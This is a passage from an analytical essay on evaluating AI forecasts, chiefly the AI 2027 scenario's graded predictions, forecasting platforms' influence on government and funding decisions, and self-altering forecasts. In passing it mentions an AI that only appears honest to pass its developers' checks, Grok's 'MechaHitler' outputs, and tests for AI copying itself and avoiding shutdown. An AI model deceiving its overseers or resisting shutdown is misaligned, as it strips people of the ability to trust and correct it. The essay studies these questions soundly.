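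Valuations also jump when a company raises money. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as $852 billion. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026. If its value grew at a steady percentage rate between the scenario's two dates, it would have reached $852 billion after nearly ten months, while OpenAI took 11. The multiplier in March was therefore about 0.9, nearly three times the October figure.

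The result for SWE-bench Verified depends on which scores count. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project found that the best actual score was 74.5%. Measured in percentage points, the rise was 2.5 instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of about 0.19.

An independent reader who checked the scenario in October 2025 judged it much more favorably, counting scores from models that used extra computing power to make several attempts at each problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% this way at the end of September, three points below the prediction and about a month late. Another reader objected that the starting score should then include extra attempts too. Scores with extra attempts had risen by 12 points in six months, whereas the scenario implied 15 points in five, so the multiplier was about 0.67. The readers also disagreed about whether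 a prediction for August had to come true by the beginning or the end of the month.

### How aggregation changes the verdict

The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. It grouped the predictions by subject and combined the group results into an overall pace multiplier of about 0.65. The 15 individual multipliers have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

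These figures are higher because compute mostly grew on schedule, and nearly half of the predictions are about compute. For example, if the seven compute multipliers averaged 0.95, the other eight must have averaged about 0.58 to give an overall mean of 0.75. The team preferred to group the predictions because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute. That reason is sensible, and the team can't have chosen grouping to flatter itself, since both alternatives would have given it a better score.

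The choice matters to anyone who uses the multiplier to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the multiplier gives the adjusted dates.

| Method | Pace multiplier | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine results by subject | 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
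| Mean of all 15 predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The AI Futures Project expects compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, so it postpones the dates in the first row to mid-2028 and mid-2030. These adjusted scenario dates differ from the dates the team members think most likely.

An error in a published graph further complicated the grading. The graph showed how quickly the length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% success would grow if the scenario's timeline was right, but its curve rose too fast. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve and 1.04 times as fast as a typical trajectory from the team's model that matched the scenario's dates. Somebody judging the model should use 1.04. But readers in April 2025 saw the faster curve, so an evaluator of the published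 forecast should use 0.66, or at least report both.

*Uplift*, the extent to which AI speeds up research on AI software, is the least certain of the metrics. Nobody can observe it directly. The team found uplift behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025. Suppose, using invented figures, that the scenario predicted a rise from 1.3 to 1.5 during the year, and the team later decided that uplift had risen from 1.1 to 1.3. They could reasonably report a multiplier of 1, because the rise was as large as predicted, or of 0, because uplift ended the year at the level where the scenario had it starting.

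One critic argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, because the rest of the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. If so, an average that treats uplift as one metric among several gives it too little weight. But uplift is also the hardest metric to measure, so giving it most of the weight would make the overall grade depend largely on the team's guesses.

### Self-grading and vague predictions

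The AI Futures Project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. It had expected companies to advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to attract users, and it had expected coding agents to become more independent. Both predictions seem right. The project admits that it overestimated the leading company's advantage, which it had put at 3 to 9 months. It now thinks the gap among the top American companies is 0 to 2 months. One accurate passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, shouldn't count toward the scenario's grade because, as the project concedes, it described what companies were already doing when the scenario appeared.

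Other passages were too vague to grade reliably. The scenario described models as "frequently updated", and the team considered this correct because companies were releasing models more often. One reader took it to mean that companies would retrain a model every day or week, and suggested a grade of B or B minus. The team had also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots behaved alarmingly without encouragement from users. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team isn't sure whether this counts as a counterexample, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

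The scenario's most important descriptive claims can't be graded yet. Its plot depends on whether an AI that appears honest has learned to be honest or only to pass its developers' checks, and according to the scenario, researchers in 2025 can't tell which.

The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record of grading its own predictions. This annual review of the field ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and a year later its writers publicly grade them and explain each grade. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A partial hit got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example because a different company did what the writers had predicted.

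The treatment of partial hits makes a large difference, especially in the latest year.

| Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score if partial hits earn nothing | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The 10 made in 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The writers invite readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, and they publish enough detail for others to challenge the grades. An organiser could go further by having two outsiders grade every prediction separately, without seeing the writers' grades, and reporting how often the two disagreed.

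Even if the grades were fair, an evaluator couldn't tell whether 48% is a good score without knowing how likely the predicted events seemed beforehand. The State of AI Report says most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. If well-informed people had given these events a 20% chance on average, getting 48% right would be excellent, but if they had given them 60%, it would be poor. The report doesn't include probabilities, so an evaluator can't tell which is closer to the truth. Its writers could easily fix this by asking a few outsiders for probabilities on the day each report comes out.

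Up to the 2024 report, the writers did best on what companies would do, scoring 75% with half credit, and worst on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each. They made only four predictions on each of those two subjects, so the difference could easily be luck. They attribute many of the misses to bad timing. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. Chips were central to American export controls by 2022, but the writers rightly still count the prediction as a miss, because many predictions come true eventually if they have no deadline.

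### What the early years say about the later story

So far, *AI 2027* has also been wrong mainly about timing. If progress is running at 65% of the predicted speed and the scenario is otherwise right, its dramatic events will arrive about one or two years late. That delay would matter a great deal to a government preparing for them, but it wouldn't remove the need to prepare.

Most of the events in the story's first year would also have happened in a much less dramatic future. People who think AI will never take over AI research could still have expected better benchmark scores, larger data centres and unreliable agents in 2025. A reader might give the scenario's later events a 10% chance. If she thinks the results of 2025 were 70% likely in a world heading for those events and 60% likely in any other, they should raise her estimate only to about 11.5%.

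She would learn more from a prediction on which the two views differ more. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. Suppose she thinks a reliable measurement is 60% likely to show a speedup of that size if the later events are coming, and 10% likely if they aren't. Her estimate that they are coming should rise from 10% to 40% if the measurement shows that speedup, and fall to about 5% if it shows much less.

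The evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is hard to compare. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. It also cites a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The trial tested older tools, and the survey relied on people's impressions. Neither measured AI research as a whole, which also depends on how much compute is available for experiments.

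For the same reason, the multiplier may be a poor guide to the later dates. Dividing every date by 0.65 assumes that the whole story will slip by the same proportion, but progress in the story speeds up in 2027 because AI improves itself. If this feedback is weaker than the team expects, superintelligence could take decades, even if coding is automated only a year late. Stronger feedback could bring events back to the original schedule. The team doubts that anyone will know with much confidence by the end of 2026 whether the rapid phase will begin in 2027.

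Some of the scenario's other predictions for 2026 are easier to check. It correctly predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue would reach nearly $20 billion in 2025, and it predicted $55 billion for 2026. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was most of the way there by August. This is impressive forecasting, especially since respondents to the 2025 survey, who were also optimistic about AI, expected much less revenue. But a company could earn that much by selling useful tools to programmers, even if those tools never took over its research.

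Grading would be more informative if people who expect slower progress published their own dated predictions for the same quantities, including uplift. An evaluator could then score only the predictions on which the two sides disagreed. The team's grades currently show how far events have departed from one scenario, but not whether anyone else's scenario would have been more accurate.

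## Whether forecasts change decisions

An accurate forecast doesn't help a decision maker who never reads it. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market whose forecasts were often more accurate than the agencies' traditional reports. But *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) found that analysts cited crowd forecasts in only about two finished reports a year. An evaluator has to study the intended users of forecasts to judge whether the forecasts change decisions.

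### From forecast to decision

Suppose forecasters tell the imaginary health ministry that its scan-reading systems have a 20% chance of failing badly next year, when the ministry had assumed 5%. As before, a failure would cost £100 million and a backup £10 million, so the ministry should buy the backup if the chance of failure is above 10%. Five things have to happen before the forecast leads the ministry to buy it.

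| Step | Good evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The official sees the forecast | It is in the papers that went to her | Many people downloaded the report |
| She understands it | She can explain what 20% means and which failures count | She says that the briefing was clear |
| She trusts it | Her own estimate moves towards it | She praises the forecasters |
| It is relevant to her choice | She said beforehand which probability would change her mind | She calls the subject important |
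| She acts on it | She changes the budget and can show why | She quotes the forecast to support an existing plan |

If each of the five steps has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the forecast changes the decision only about 8% of the time. If greater accuracy led officials to trust the forecasters 90% of the time, the figure would rise only to about 12%, because the other four steps would still fail as often as before. An organiser should therefore find out which step fails most often before paying for more accuracy.

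### What happened to the government platforms

In the US market, which ran on a classified network, employees traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test, and the price showed how likely the traders thought the event was. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, helped start the market and also funded a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, asked people directly for probabilities and gave more weight to forecasters with good records. This method was even more accurate than the market, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use such forecasts in finished reports.

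The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it over, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running an established system was outside their research remit. The market's funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why the agencies had used the forecasts so little. They began with five possible explanations and counted the interviewees whose answers fit each one.

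| Explanation | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted methods they couldn't follow | 8% |

The top three explanations were much more common than the other two, but their order means little because the difference between 60% and 48% is only three people. The researchers took these figures from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, so an interviewee who recommended finding a senior sponsor may have given good advice for future projects without explaining why the old one failed.

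The interviews are more useful for showing why forecasts didn't influence decisions. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, so the forecasts weren't relevant. An analyst who had ignored the market said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Another interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. More accurate forecasts would not have helped with the first or last of these problems.

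Sixty percent of the interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others thought analysts would treat this as a formality. Under a requirement, readers would at least see the forecasts, but citations would be nearly useless as evidence of influence, because analysts would have to cite even forecasts they had ignored.

Britain's equivalent was Cosmic Bazaar, which the government launched in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting covid rates and the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. INFER (2023), an American forecasting platform that had agreed to ask some of the same questions, reported that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and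 several allied countries by February 2023. An INFER researcher said that both platforms had already had a positive impact on policy but didn't name a policy that either had changed.

The end of Cosmic Bazaar is harder to document. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers of crowd forecasting platforms to come forward, without mentioning Cosmic Bazaar or saying whether it wanted a replacement. The Swift Centre's executive director says the UK has closed its internal forecasting market, but gives no date or reason. An evaluator would need to ask the Cabinet Office what it bought, if anything, and which intelligence assessments used Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts.

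INFER, a public forecasting platform that aimed to inform US policy, has also closed. It started at Georgetown University and later moved to the University of Maryland. In September 2024, RAND relaunched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, hoping to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting programme on US policy questions (RAND 2024). RAND has since ended the programme but keeps a read-only archive that includes the forecasters' accuracy rankings. An evaluator can use these rankings to help identify good forecasters, but not to find out whether anyone in government used the forecasts.

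A government can close a useful programme because its sponsor leaves or its budget shrinks, so these closures are weak evidence that the forecasts had no influence. The low number of citations in the US is stronger evidence, because analysts there had to write reports on the same subjects and had ten years to cite the market.

### Why percentages don't reach ministers

The Swift Centre's director thinks that forecasts often fail at the first two steps. At the UK Treasury, where he used to work, other officials check advice before a minister sees it. He says they will probably send back a paper containing a raw percentage because it looks too technical. If the percentage gets through, the minister may not know what to do with it, and he says some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly.

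He thinks exposing disagreement matters more than small gains in accuracy, because decision makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. The backup example partly supports him, because small gains in accuracy change only close decisions, where mistakes usually do little harm. Correcting a forecast from 5% to 7% wouldn't change the ministry's decision, because both figures are below the 10% threshold. Correcting it from 9% to 11% would, but the ministry would gain only £1 million on average, because it would spend £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £11 million.

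Now suppose the finance director puts the chance at 2% and the head of technology puts it at 42%. Discussing this disagreement openly helps only if it leads them to a reasonably accurate forecast. If the true chance is 3% but they split the difference at 22%, they will buy the backup and spend £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £3 million.

The director would consider the exercise a success if officials reasoned more carefully, even if they gave the minister the same advice. In that case the exercise wouldn't have improved this decision, though it might improve later ones. To check for this benefit, an evaluator could ask independent readers to judge the officials' next few papers alongside papers from similar teams, without telling the readers which team had taken part.

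The founder of Cultivate Labs, which built RAND's platform, also doubts that more accuracy would help much. His companies have worked with more than 150 organisations over 20 years, and he says that those that left did so because too few employees took part or managers didn't use the results, and that none left because the forecasts were too inaccurate. In his experience, managers ignored accurate forecasts about delays and product demand when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up control. He has a commercial interest in defending the forecasts' quality, and his company now promotes a different approach in which forecasts are part of a broader story. Still, his explanation is close to what the US interviewees said about professional incentives.

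He suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. The health ministry could announce in January that it will buy the backup if the March forecast is above 10%. An evaluator could then see whether it did. The minister could still refuse, but she would have to explain why.

### The dispute over forecasting grants

In spring 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the ways of doing the most good, should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. He could point to hens that no longer live in cages and to roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, but not to decisions that forecasts had demonstrably improved. He accepted that funders should sometimes back long shots, but thought they should stop when those projects don't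 succeed. He thought forecasting keeps its funding partly because effective altruists enjoy it.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable systems and had advised senior US national security officials. As a public example, he said the XPT had helped prompt a funder's call for better AI benchmarks. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure.

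Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for the lack of public evidence, but outsiders would see just as little if the private influence were small. The explanation therefore shouldn't change their estimate of that influence much. Think tanks are a fairer comparison than malaria nets, but comparing forecasting with them doesn't show that it is good value. The chief executive says that most evaluations of think tanks have disappointed him, so forecasting could do as well as think tanks without anybody knowing whether either was worth the money. He also accepts that most of his institute's work should compete with other AI projects for funding.

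Forecasts that influence decisions can also make them worse. One critic argued that superforecasters greatly underestimate the risk of extinction from AI, so advice based on their views might have weakened companies' safety policies. The institute's chief executive answered that its work in this area had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That answers the specific objection, although both groups could be wrong. After establishing that a forecast changed a company's policy, an evaluator still has to ask whether the policy improved.

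The chief executive wrote that he was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.

### Testing the benchmark case

Of the examples given by the institute's chief executive, the call for benchmarks is the easiest to check, because the funder published its reasons. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for tests of whether AI agents could do important real-world tasks. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. The chief executive says the XPT partly inspired the call by showing that participants expected AI systems to reach the ceiling on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that progress on those benchmarks didn't explain why people disagreed about AI's impact.

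Evaluators can use *contribution analysis* to test a claim that an exercise influenced a decision. They write down how the influence is supposed to have happened, then list other explanations for the decision. They work out what evidence they would expect to find in records and interviews if each explanation were true, look for it, and judge how much the exercise contributed. Samotin and colleagues similarly compared five explanations for the agencies' neglect of forecasts, but they relied on interviews and didn't check them against internal records.

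The call has at least four plausible explanations, and more than one could be right.

| Explanation | Support in Open Philanthropy's text | Record that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The XPT showed that existing benchmarks don't settle disagreements about risk | A footnote describes this result | A memo proposing the call because of the XPT |
| Language models such as GPT-4 had improved surprisingly fast | The opening sentence gives this as background | Plans for the call that predate the staff's knowledge of the XPT results |
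| Researchers were already criticising benchmarks | Open Philanthropy refers to several critics | Notes from conversations with those researchers |
| Other groups had started testing AI agents for dangerous abilities | It recommends tests by METR and Anthropic as examples | Early drafts modelled on those tests |

In a footnote about the XPT, Open Philanthropy compares the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The most worried gave a median 7.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the least worried gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best AI system in 2030 to score about 87% on the MATH benchmark and 89% on MMLU. Open Philanthropy uses this as an example of how people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what AI will do.

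Another footnote draws on the institute's later project with worried and sceptical forecasters, which hadn't yet been published. The worried group gave a 28.3% chance that, by 2030, testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave 1%, and would have become more worried if testers had found this. Open Philanthropy called this preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic benchmarks could change people's minds. It supports the call more directly than the XPT does, because it concerns the kind of test Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. The institute's Ezra Karger was also one of 13 outsiders Open Philanthropy thanked for comments on a draft.

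The text therefore supports the claim that the institute's research on disagreement contributed to the call, but it gives less support to the claim about benchmarks reaching their ceiling. Open Philanthropy used the expected 2030 scores in the footnote to show that the two groups agreed, not to argue that the benchmarks would soon be useless.

A footnote, like a sentence copied from a foresight report, is only weak evidence of influence. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% estimate that the XPT affected the decision to launch the call. If she thinks the footnote was 90% likely if the XPT had an effect and 60% likely if it didn't, finding it raises her estimate only to 39%. An early memo that proposed the call because of the XPT would be much rarer but stronger evidence. If she thought such a memo was 30% likely with an effect and 3% likely without one, finding it would raise her estimate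 from 30% to 81%.

Open Philanthropy would probably have launched a similar call without the XPT. GPT-4 had already made people ask what AI agents would soon be able to do, and METR had already built some of the tests that Open Philanthropy wanted others to imitate. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of the call, disclosed that her husband had founded the research centre where METR began, so she probably knew about that work anyway.

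The institute may have had more effect on the design. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on which high scores would worry sceptics and low scores would reassure people who expected a catastrophe. That aim closely resembles the institute's search for questions that would change both sides' minds. Comparing early and late drafts could show whether Open Philanthropy added it after reading the institute's results.

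If the call had a 90% chance of going ahead without the XPT, the tournament raised that chance by at most 10 percentage points, which accounts for at most $2.5 million of the $25 million in expectation. Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent that money on something else, so the benefit is only the difference in value between the two uses. If the benchmarks did 20% more good than the alternative, the gain would be equivalent to at most $500,000 in extra grants. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why quoting the full $25 million would greatly overstate the XPT's effect.

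Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for a later round reports that UK and US government institutes used two benchmarks funded by the earlier call, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. This is good evidence that the grants were useful. It doesn't show that the benchmarks brought sceptics and worried experts closer together, which Open Philanthropy had hoped they would do. Open Philanthropy recognised that better benchmarks could speed up the development of dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. One critic complained that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing AI agents.

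### What the proposed measures would miss

People in the dispute suggested several ways to measure influence on decisions.

| Measure | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Who uses forecasts in public | Private use, and whether anyone chose differently |
| Confidential case studies judged by funders | How a forecast entered a private decision | Failures that the organiser leaves out, and objections from outsiders |
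| Share of spending that forecasts inform | How much money a forecast could affect | Whether people spent it better, and decisions that involve little money |
| Randomised trials | Whether forecasts caused different choices | Rare decisions and slow effects through public debate |

The institute already has targets for citations in prominent publications. Citations are easy to count, but the XPT footnote would count the same whether the tournament had prompted the call or only illustrated it. Where people normally cite what they use, as in intelligence reports, a low count can be more informative than a high one.

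Case studies could cover the confidential influence that the chief executive describes. The institute has asked its funders to judge them, but the funders chose to support the institute and may want to believe they were right. Coefficient Giving also ran a smaller call alongside its call for benchmarks, and the smaller call's $2 million in grants included an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. A reviewer with no stake in forecasting could sign a confidentiality agreement and examine a random sample of the institute's partnerships. The sample should be random because three impressive case studies are much stronger evidence if the institute had four partnerships than if it had forty.

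An economist who runs a platform for predicting research results suggested tracking which parts of an organisation use forecasts and how much they spend. This would be practical, but "use" could mean anything from changing a grant to reading a report before approving the grant. Another contributor wanted to count only decisions that a forecast had determined. This would prevent inflated claims, but it would leave out forecasts that changed a budget slightly or tipped a decision that also had other causes.

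The economist knew of no completed randomised trial of whether forecasts improve such decisions, but said she was working on one. A trial would provide the best evidence of cause and effect for decisions that an organisation makes often, such as small grants. If officials normally approve 50% of applications and forecasts raise this to 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would then have to follow the funded projects to learn whether approving more of them was an improvement. A government that decides once whether to sign an AI treaty can't run such a trial, so an evaluator would have to use contribution analysis instead.

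### A rough estimate of the benefit

The economist also said that she could think of governments and other organisations, together spending more than $100 billion a year, that were interested in forecasts. She expected most of them to do nothing substantive with the results. She asked what share of the money forecasts actually inform, perhaps 1%, and how much they improve its use. A rough estimate of the benefit multiplies these quantities:

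Annual benefit = total spending × share informed × improvement

If spending is $100 billion a year and forecasts inform 1% of it, they inform $1 billion a year. If they improve the use of that money by 1%, it does as much good as $1.01 billion would have done without them. The last column compares the benefit with the critic's figure of nearly $100 million for past funding.

| Improvement | Annual benefit | Time to repay $100 million |
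|---|---|---|
| −1% | −$10 million | Never |
| 0.1% | $1 million | 100 years |
| 1% | $10 million | 10 years |
| 10% | $100 million | 1 year |

Nobody has measured how much forecasts improve decisions, so a supporter could assume 10% and a critic 0.1% without contradicting any known fact. The share of decisions informed by forecasts affects the answer just as strongly, but an organisation could find it in its own records.

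The improvement is easier to study when split into the share of money moved and how much more good that money does. Suppose forecasts lead officials to move 2% of the informed money, and it does 25% more good in its new use. The improvement is then 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%, worth $5 million a year. An evaluator can estimate how much money moved by comparing budgets before and after officials saw the forecasts, preferably with a comparison group. Finding out whether the money did more good takes longer. If officials moved it to worse projects as often as to better ones, with gains and losses of similar size, the improvement would be about zero.

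The estimate also treats a charitable dollar and a government dollar as equally valuable. If the best charities do ten times as much good per dollar as ordinary government spending, the $100 million could have done as much good as $1 billion of that spending. Even a 10% improvement would then take ten years to do that much good.

However, a funder deciding on a new grant can't recover the $100 million already spent and should compare only the extra cost with the extra benefit. Suppose a $5 million grant would raise the share of spending that forecasts inform from 1% to 1.2%, or by $200 million a year. Assuming a grant dollar is worth as much as a dollar of that spending, making the $200 million 0.5% more effective would repay the grant in five years, while a 0.05% improvement would take fifty. The funder could pay for only the first year, then renew the grant if the forecasts had led officials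 to reallocate enough money to justify it.

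## When the purposes conflict or are disputed

A funder may want an exercise to improve decisions, while its authors mainly want to predict accurately and its critics worry about its effect on the public. The authors' own aims can also conflict, which complicates evaluation. *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy, but its authors also hoped the catastrophe it described wouldn't happen. If the scenario alarmed governments into preventing the catastrophe, its forecast would be wrong even though the authors got the outcome they wanted.

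The AI Futures Project stated its aims for the scenario in several places. *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a copy of the website's introduction, includes the hope for a broad conversation and the statement that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a launch note reposted by Manuel, Kokotajlo also hoped that the story would be close enough to reality to help people prepare. The project later ranked its priorities in a reply to a reader, putting being correct first, then explaining ideas engagingly to a wide audience, and then perhaps reaching powerful groups. An evaluator can use this ranking to decide which aim matters more when two conflict, but it would have been better to publish it with the scenario.

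Accuracy and wide appeal conflicted early on. Kokotajlo's median had moved later during the writing, but the team largely kept the story's dates because, Lifland told AXRP, changing them would have taken a lot of work. Lifland also thinks the title helped make readers focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. A vaguer title might have caused fewer misunderstandings but also attracted fewer readers.

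### Five readings of one scenario

People have read *AI 2027* in at least five ways, and each reading needs different evidence.

| Reading | What supports it | What an evaluator would check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | It contains dated, numerical predictions | Whether events match them |
| Warning | The authors hoped that the events wouldn't happen | Whether readers took precautions because of it |
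| Fiction | It has a plot, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to be engaging | Whether the authors chose events for their likelihood or their drama |
| Advocacy | Racing ends in catastrophe and slowing down ends better | Whether readers came to favour a slowdown |
| Help to AI companies | Powerful AI arrives soon, during a race with China | Whether companies used it to raise money or to justify weaker safeguards |

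A review of *AI 2027* in Inference magazine recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade. The reviewer agreed that AI would progress quickly but thought the authors had reasoned backwards from a dramatic ending. Kokotajlo disputes this in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with Sun. He says most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team was trying to guess what would happen. Early drafts could help to settle this. Kokotajlo recalls one in which a California AI safety bill became law, which the team changed when the bill failed. This is a small sign that they were trying to match reality, though a harder test would be whether they ever replaced a dramatic event with a duller one because it was more likely.

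In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". One of his arguments is that the future will almost certainly differ from the story. Kokotajlo agrees, and told Sun that the chance of exactly this scenario is extremely small. The same is true of any detailed forecast, so that doesn't make this one fiction. Marcus's complaint that the reasoning behind the main prediction is thin is more useful, because evaluators can check it against the team's published research.

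Marcus also says that the scenario is practically marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors will pay more if they think human-level AI is close. Kokotajlo told Sun that he worries about companies using the scenario to raise money, and about them citing China as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he argues that they would find other excuses without the scenario, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. Neither man offers evidence of how investors reacted. An evaluator could ask investors for the presentations companies showed them, and check whether any included the scenario and whether it affected how much they invested.

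An evaluator should ask separately what the authors meant to do and what readers took from the story, because the scenario could work as advocacy even if the authors didn't intend it to. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote the hopeful ending partly to explore what success would look like, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident. But someone who reads that racing kills everyone and slowing down doesn't may reasonably conclude that the authors recommend slowing down.

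### Whether the story hid people's choices

Saffron Huang objects to the form of the scenario as well as its content. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica Dai, she argues that a smooth story by credentialled forecasters makes the future seem inevitable. Although Huang works on AI's effects on society, she found nothing in the scenario to help her decide what to do, and a friend in AI safety found it discouraging. She also dislikes that humanity's fate depends on a close vote by a small committee. Dai would have liked the scenario to mark its critical points and describe what governments or companies could do at each.

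By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her on social media that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have much influence on events. He said recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to relying on a few powerful people. Huang thinks he underrates his influence, and asks why the team didn't wait until it could publish the recommendations too.

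Researchers could test part of Huang's objection cheaply by randomly giving readers either the original story or a version that marks the decision points and lists possible actions. They would ask both groups how avoidable the catastrophe seemed and, a month later, whether they had done anything about it. If readers of the second version felt less helpless and did more, the authors could have served their readers better without changing their forecast. If the groups gave similar answers, the form of the story would matter less than she thinks.

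### Forecasts that change what they predict

Huang argues more broadly that publishing a forecast can change the probability of what it predicts. A forecast that does this is *self-altering*. Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) the true probability after people react to the forecast. A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain, so f(p) is the same for every p.

Suppose forecasters publish the chance that a failure of scan-reading systems will harm patients next year. The higher the number, the more spare staff hospitals keep, so that:

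f(p) = 0.4 − 0.5p

The forecast is self-consistent if the true chance still equals the published number after hospitals react:

p = 0.4 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.4 and p ≈ 0.27

The table compares this forecast with three others. The last column gives the expected Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Published probability | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27% | 0.196 |
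| 32.5% | 24% | 0.189 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.640 |

Publishing 40% is less accurate than publishing 27%, but it prevents more harm because it lowers the true chance to 20%. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy would prefer 27%, while a patient would prefer 40%. Publishing 80% would be even better for the patient, but forecasters couldn't keep doing it, because hospitals that heard 80% every year and never saw a failure would stop listening. If their reaction weakened to f(p) = 0.4 − 0.1p, publishing 80% would lower the chance only to 32%.

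In the second row, forecasters who wanted the best Brier score would publish 32.5%, even though they would know the true chance would be about 24%. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score normally rewards honesty, but it isn't guaranteed to when the forecast can change the outcome. Here, exaggerating the chance makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict.

Sometimes no published forecast can be right, because the response to it changes the chance of the event. Suppose the ministry buys a backup whenever the published chance is at least 30%, and the backup cuts the true chance from 40% to 10%. Any forecast below 30% is then too low, because the true chance stays at 40% without the backup, and any forecast of 30% or more is too high, because the ministry buys the backup and the chance falls to 10%.

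A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If the true chance of an event is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p when the published forecast is p, the self-consistent forecast is 20%, and publishing 60% raises the true chance to 40%. Huang gives venture capital as an example, because investors' excitement about a technology can bring in the money that makes it succeed.

Sometimes two different forecasts would both be accurate. Suppose companies will race to build superhuman AI only if a respected forecaster gives it at least a 50% chance of arriving soon. The actual chance is 70% if they race and 20% if they don't. The forecaster will be right whether she publishes 20% or 70%, but publishing 70% will start a race. She couldn't defend that choice by saying that she was only trying to be accurate.

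Kokotajlo thinks *AI 2027* made little difference to companies' behaviour, which would mean that f(p) is nearly flat for them. Huang thinks the effect could be larger, and nobody has measured it. If the scenario lowered the chance of a global catastrophe only from 20% to 19.9%, that would still be very valuable, but no scoring method could detect it. A rise to 20.1% would be equally harmful and just as hard to detect, so an evaluator can't assume that a small effect was a good one.

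### Forecasts that depend on policy

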